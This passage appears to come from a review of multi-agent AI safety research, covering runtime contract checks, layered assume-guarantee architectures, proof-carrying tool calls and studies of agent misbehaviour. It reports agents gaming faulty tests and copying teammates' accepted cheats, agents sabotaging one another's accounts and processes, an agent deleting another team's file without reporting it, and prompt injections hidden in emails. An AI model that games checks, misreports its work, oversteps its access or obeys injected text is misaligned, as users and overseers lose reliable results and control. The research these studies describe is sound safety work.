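| IDLE | The assumption has failed for good | The policy service returns invalid data |

ContrAgent checks each call before the tool runs, so it blocks the $50 refund and returns the reason to the model. If the contract also requires a confirmation after every refund, the verdict stays ACTIVE while the confirmation is missing, because the agent may still send it. If the session ends without one, the verdict becomes FAIL.

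ContrAgent can also score finished records, but this scoring has the same loophole as the plain reading of contracts. If an unsupervised agent refunds $50 and the policy service sends invalid data an hour later, the final verdict is IDLE, which excuses the agent, although the verdict just after the refund would have been FAIL. An auditor should therefore ask for the verdict after every call as well as the final one.

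Xiao and colleagues leave combining the contracts of several agents to future work. The live check looks suited to agents that rely on each other's guarantees, because it requires each agent to keep its guarantee until its assumption has failed. If calls take effect one at a time, and only an agent's own calls can break its guarantee, this requirement is equivalent to the stricter reading of a contract that circular proofs need.

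They tested the live check on customer-service tasks with written procedures, in seven domains such as banking and healthcare:

| Safeguard | Success on permitted tasks | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| The procedure is in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

When a weaker model was used, the blocking rate fell from 94% to 45% with written instructions but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

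The contracts protect only against behavior that their rules cover. Xiao and colleagues checked them against 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models. The contracts detected about 75% of the runs, and the researchers attribute the misses to missing rules. In another test, attackers hid instructions in emails and other text that the agents read. Contracts written without knowledge of these attacks reduced their success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, and some of these attacks only changed what the agent told the user.

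A count of breaches is also of little use unless one knows which rules the agents broke. In a third test, 97–99% of the successful runs by Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which is much less serious than an unauthorised refund.

### Does every agent need three layers?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can make such an agent safe. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. Three layers check what it does:

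- The user layer compares the plan with the instruction and the house rules before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer checks whether the robot is certified to work under the present conditions. It removes Room 15 from the plan because a clinical procedure is under way there.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

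Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, so this is an ordered proof with probabilities. In the paper's example, the three layers keep their guarantees in 95%, 90% and 92% of runs. The failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23%, so all three layers succeed in at least 77% of runs. If the second layer succeeds in 94% of the runs in which the first does, and the third in 96% of the runs in which the first two do, the exact figure is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 85.7%.

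The paper's other formulas need checking before use. One adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together to the 77%, and the paper presents the result, 83.0%, as another lower bound. It is actually an upper bound, because it overcounts runs in which all three layers fail. The paper's exact calculation from the same inputs gives 82.6%, which is below the claimed lower bound.

That exact figure also disagrees with the 85.7% because the inputs are inconsistent. If the first two layers both succeed in 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% of runs, and the second succeeds in 90% overall, then the second succeeds while the first fails in only 0.7% of all runs. The first fails in 5% of runs, so both must fail in 4.3%, but the other calculation assumes 2%.

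Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are *necessary* because the three checks need information that becomes available at different times: first the instruction, then the state of the surroundings, then the movement itself. They conclude that a design with fewer stages must either omit something or contain the three stages in a hidden form. But then a single program that makes all three checks at the right times counts as a three-layer design, so it cannot be a counterexample. The argument shows that some checks have to wait for information, but not that separate components have to make them. Separate components do make it easier for an auditor to measure how often each check fails.

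The boundary between the first two layers is also less firm than the paper claims. Bensalem and colleagues require the instruction check to finish before the robot observes anything, on the grounds that physical actions are often irreversible. But looking down a corridor is usually harmless. The robot could look first, then check the instruction and the surroundings together before it moves, and keep monitoring both afterwards. It is also unclear what the functional layer would do for an agent that only sends payments.

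The framework covers a single agent. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that other agents can mislead that agent with messages that contain no openly malicious instruction, and they suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to an authorised person. They note that the usual statistical methods for estimating the probabilities do not apply directly, because each step of a run depends on the earlier ones.

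### A proof with every tool call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a guarantee without probabilities. The agent must attach to each tool call a formal proof that the call keeps the contract whatever the tool returns. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent has no other access to anything the contract protects.

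The agent has to find the proof, which is much harder than checking it, but nobody needs to trust the agent. It justifies one action at a time, whereas a shield requires someone to work out the safe actions in advance. However, a safe call does not run if the agent fails to find a proof.

In one example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee until the agency's agent proves that the work is complete.

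The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, which is recorded and returned again if the agent repeats the request. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. Neither rejected call has a valid proof, so the Airlock does not need to detect the agency's self-interest or the fraud.

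Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold at every moment, including while a call is running, even if the agent is malicious. The proof makes no assumption about the agent, so other agents can rely on the contract's guarantee in an ordered proof.

However, the clauses are about records, which may not match the world. The hotel's rating comes from a language model that looks at photos and reviews, and both parties agree in advance to treat its answer as the truth. If the photos are fake, the family may end up in a bad hotel even though the agent kept the contract. If a hotel charges more than the booking tool's description allows, the family may spend over €2,000 while the record shows less. Ciliberto and colleagues set out the conditions under which a compliant record implies a safe world, and they make someone responsible for each assumption. But a person still has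 to establish that the assumptions are true.

The clauses may also leave out something the parties wanted. As printed, the goal in the example requires a visa and a hotel for each of the three nights, but it does not require the hotels to be in the same city.

Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for one agent under one contract. Suppose two agents, each with a proven spending limit of €2,000, share an account that holds €3,000. Both can keep their contracts and still overdraw the account together. Someone has to set limits that add up to no more than €3,000, or have one Airlock check the shared balance.

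### How one accepted cheat spreads

These checks enforce only rules written in terms of tool calls. For everything else, each agent relies on how the others behave.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents keep to a rule when they see others break it. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, most of which ran on the model gpt-5.6-luna.

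Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's previous program, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These cheats came from live teammates, so some of the difference could reflect tasks that were easier to cheat on. But the rate also rose sharply when Vaid planted one accepted cheat in the record, from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1.

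Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The timing of warnings also mattered, as did the cheat's label in the record. After an honest agent had pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted.

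The instructions forbade cheating regardless of what the other agents did, so every copied cheat was a breach. But the agents acted as if their promise were conditional on the others keeping theirs. Many wrote that they had copied the cheat because the team had accepted it. Vaid relies more on the experiments that changed only the label than on these explanations, because a model's written reasoning can omit the real cause of its behaviour. The agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that every honest program failed, which may explain why many copied cheats that had been rejected.

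Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' latest programs, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters reached 30% in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings.

Cheating did not always persist. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat continued to a new problem in the same conversation, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated.

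Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the other models, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Which models copy cheats may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied them far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates do not measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work.

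### Goals that no agent has promised to meet

A team can also cause harm even when every agent does its part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and every missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

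No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it treated no one else, the average cost would be $1,445, which was too high. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams sacrificed safety much more often than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, so a good result on one task did not predict a good result on another.

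Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found a problem outside their own part, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to others. In contract terms, the programmers' guarantees did not together imply the property that the hospital needed. Group chats and reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. The safety lead takes on the missing guarantee and can make the changes needed to meet it.

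In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents' goals conflicted. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly stopped the others' processes. In 98% of 120 runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed on a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or without a settlement.

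Two checks from ordinary contract design would have caught this before the agents started. The first would have shown that all three agents could change the same program and that no rule decided which was responsible for it. The second is a check for inconsistent goals, which ContrAgent's test for conflicting contracts could have detected if someone had written the agents' goals as contracts.

Sometimes an agent's behaviour is harmful only because many other agents do the same thing. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process a limited number of jobs, and they flooded it with up to 30 requests per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. A contract can prevent this by limiting how often each agent may send requests, but the right limit depends on the number of agents.

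### From one agent's rate to a group's

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's figure is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

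OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

Suppose a company runs 100 agents once each, and each cheats with probability 0.8%, independently of the others. The probability that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. The nTe bound, which does not require independence, is 80%.

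The 0.8% is uncertain. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had only one variant, there would have been 125 runs, and 0.8% would be one cheat. The true rate could then be as high as about 4%, in which case the chance that at least one of 100 independent agents cheats would be 98%.

An average over scenarios can also hide a shared weakness. A model that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 also has an average of 0.8%. If all 100 agents face the same scenario, picked at random, the chance that any of them cheats is only about 4%, but when it happens, about 20 agents cheat at once.

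When agents can see each other's work, their cheating rate can change even before any of them cheats. In Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was empty, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. The nTe bound still holds for such a team, because it depends only on the rate at which agents cheat while nobody has cheated yet. But the company has to measure that rate in the team, with the instructions and shared files that the agents will use.

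Copying also weakens a ten-agent vote that can tolerate up to three cheats. If each agent cheats independently with probability 0.8%, the chance that four or more cheat is about eight in ten million. Suppose instead that as soon as one cheats, the others see it and each copies it with probability 94%, as in Vaid's teams. Then four or more cheat almost every time anyone does, so the chance rises to about 7.7%. Real agents may copy much less, but the 0.8% figure doesn't measure how often they copy.

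A model that rarely cheats when it sees no other cheats may still copy one it does see. With no accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated less often than gpt-5.6-terra (9% against 17%), but with one accepted cheat, it cheated more often (86% against 58%). Vaid did not test GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that wanted to use it in a group could plant a cheat in the shared record and count how many agents copy it.
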